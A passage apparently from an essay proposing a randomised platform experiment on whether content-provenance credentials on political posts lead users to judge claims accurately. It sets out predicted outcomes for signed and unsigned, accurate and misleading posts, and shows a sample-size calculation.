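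3. Fact-checkers who can't see the credentials classify the political posts as accurate, misleading or false. A panel with members from both parties reviews their decisions.
4. The next day, users answer questions about claims in posts that appeared in their feeds, without any mention of credentials. For the official rally video, they might say whether the candidate promised to keep the hospital open regardless of state funding.
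5. Only at the end of the campaign do users answer questions about whether they noticed the credentials, what they think the credentials mean, and how far they trust each source.

The platform should randomly assign users, rather than posts, to the different credential displays. If it labelled random posts in everyone's feed, the labels could also change how users judged the unlabelled posts, which would bias the comparison. Before the experiment, the platform should also record each user's party and trust in each signer, so that opposite reactions from different groups do not cancel out in the average.

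The researchers would study posts already circulating, so they would not have to create or spread false political content. They could send every participant the fact-checks before election day.

The two readings predict different results for two of the four kinds of post:

| Post | If viewers use the details | If viewers take provenance for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and accurate | Belief rises | Belief rises |
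| Signed but misleading, like the official version | Belief falls, because the history shows the cut | Belief rises |
| Genuine but unsigned, like the woman's original | Belief stays the same | Belief falls |
| False and unsigned, like the fabricated clip | Belief falls | Belief falls |

Credentials would look successful under either reading in an experiment that used only the first and last kinds. Comparing the two panels would also show whether one sentence of explanation is enough to correct the misunderstanding.

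The number of users needed depends heavily on how many of them notice the credential. Suppose a display changes the share of people who believe a claim from 50 to 53 per cent, about the size of the benefit that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. With one answer from each person, the usual standards (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level) call for about 4,400 people per group:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

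If only one user in ten notices the icon and the others are unaffected, the average change falls to 0.3 percentage points. Because the change is squared in the formula, each group then needs about 440,000 people. Collecting several answers from each user would reduce that number, but a university would still struggle to recruit enough people without a large platform's help.
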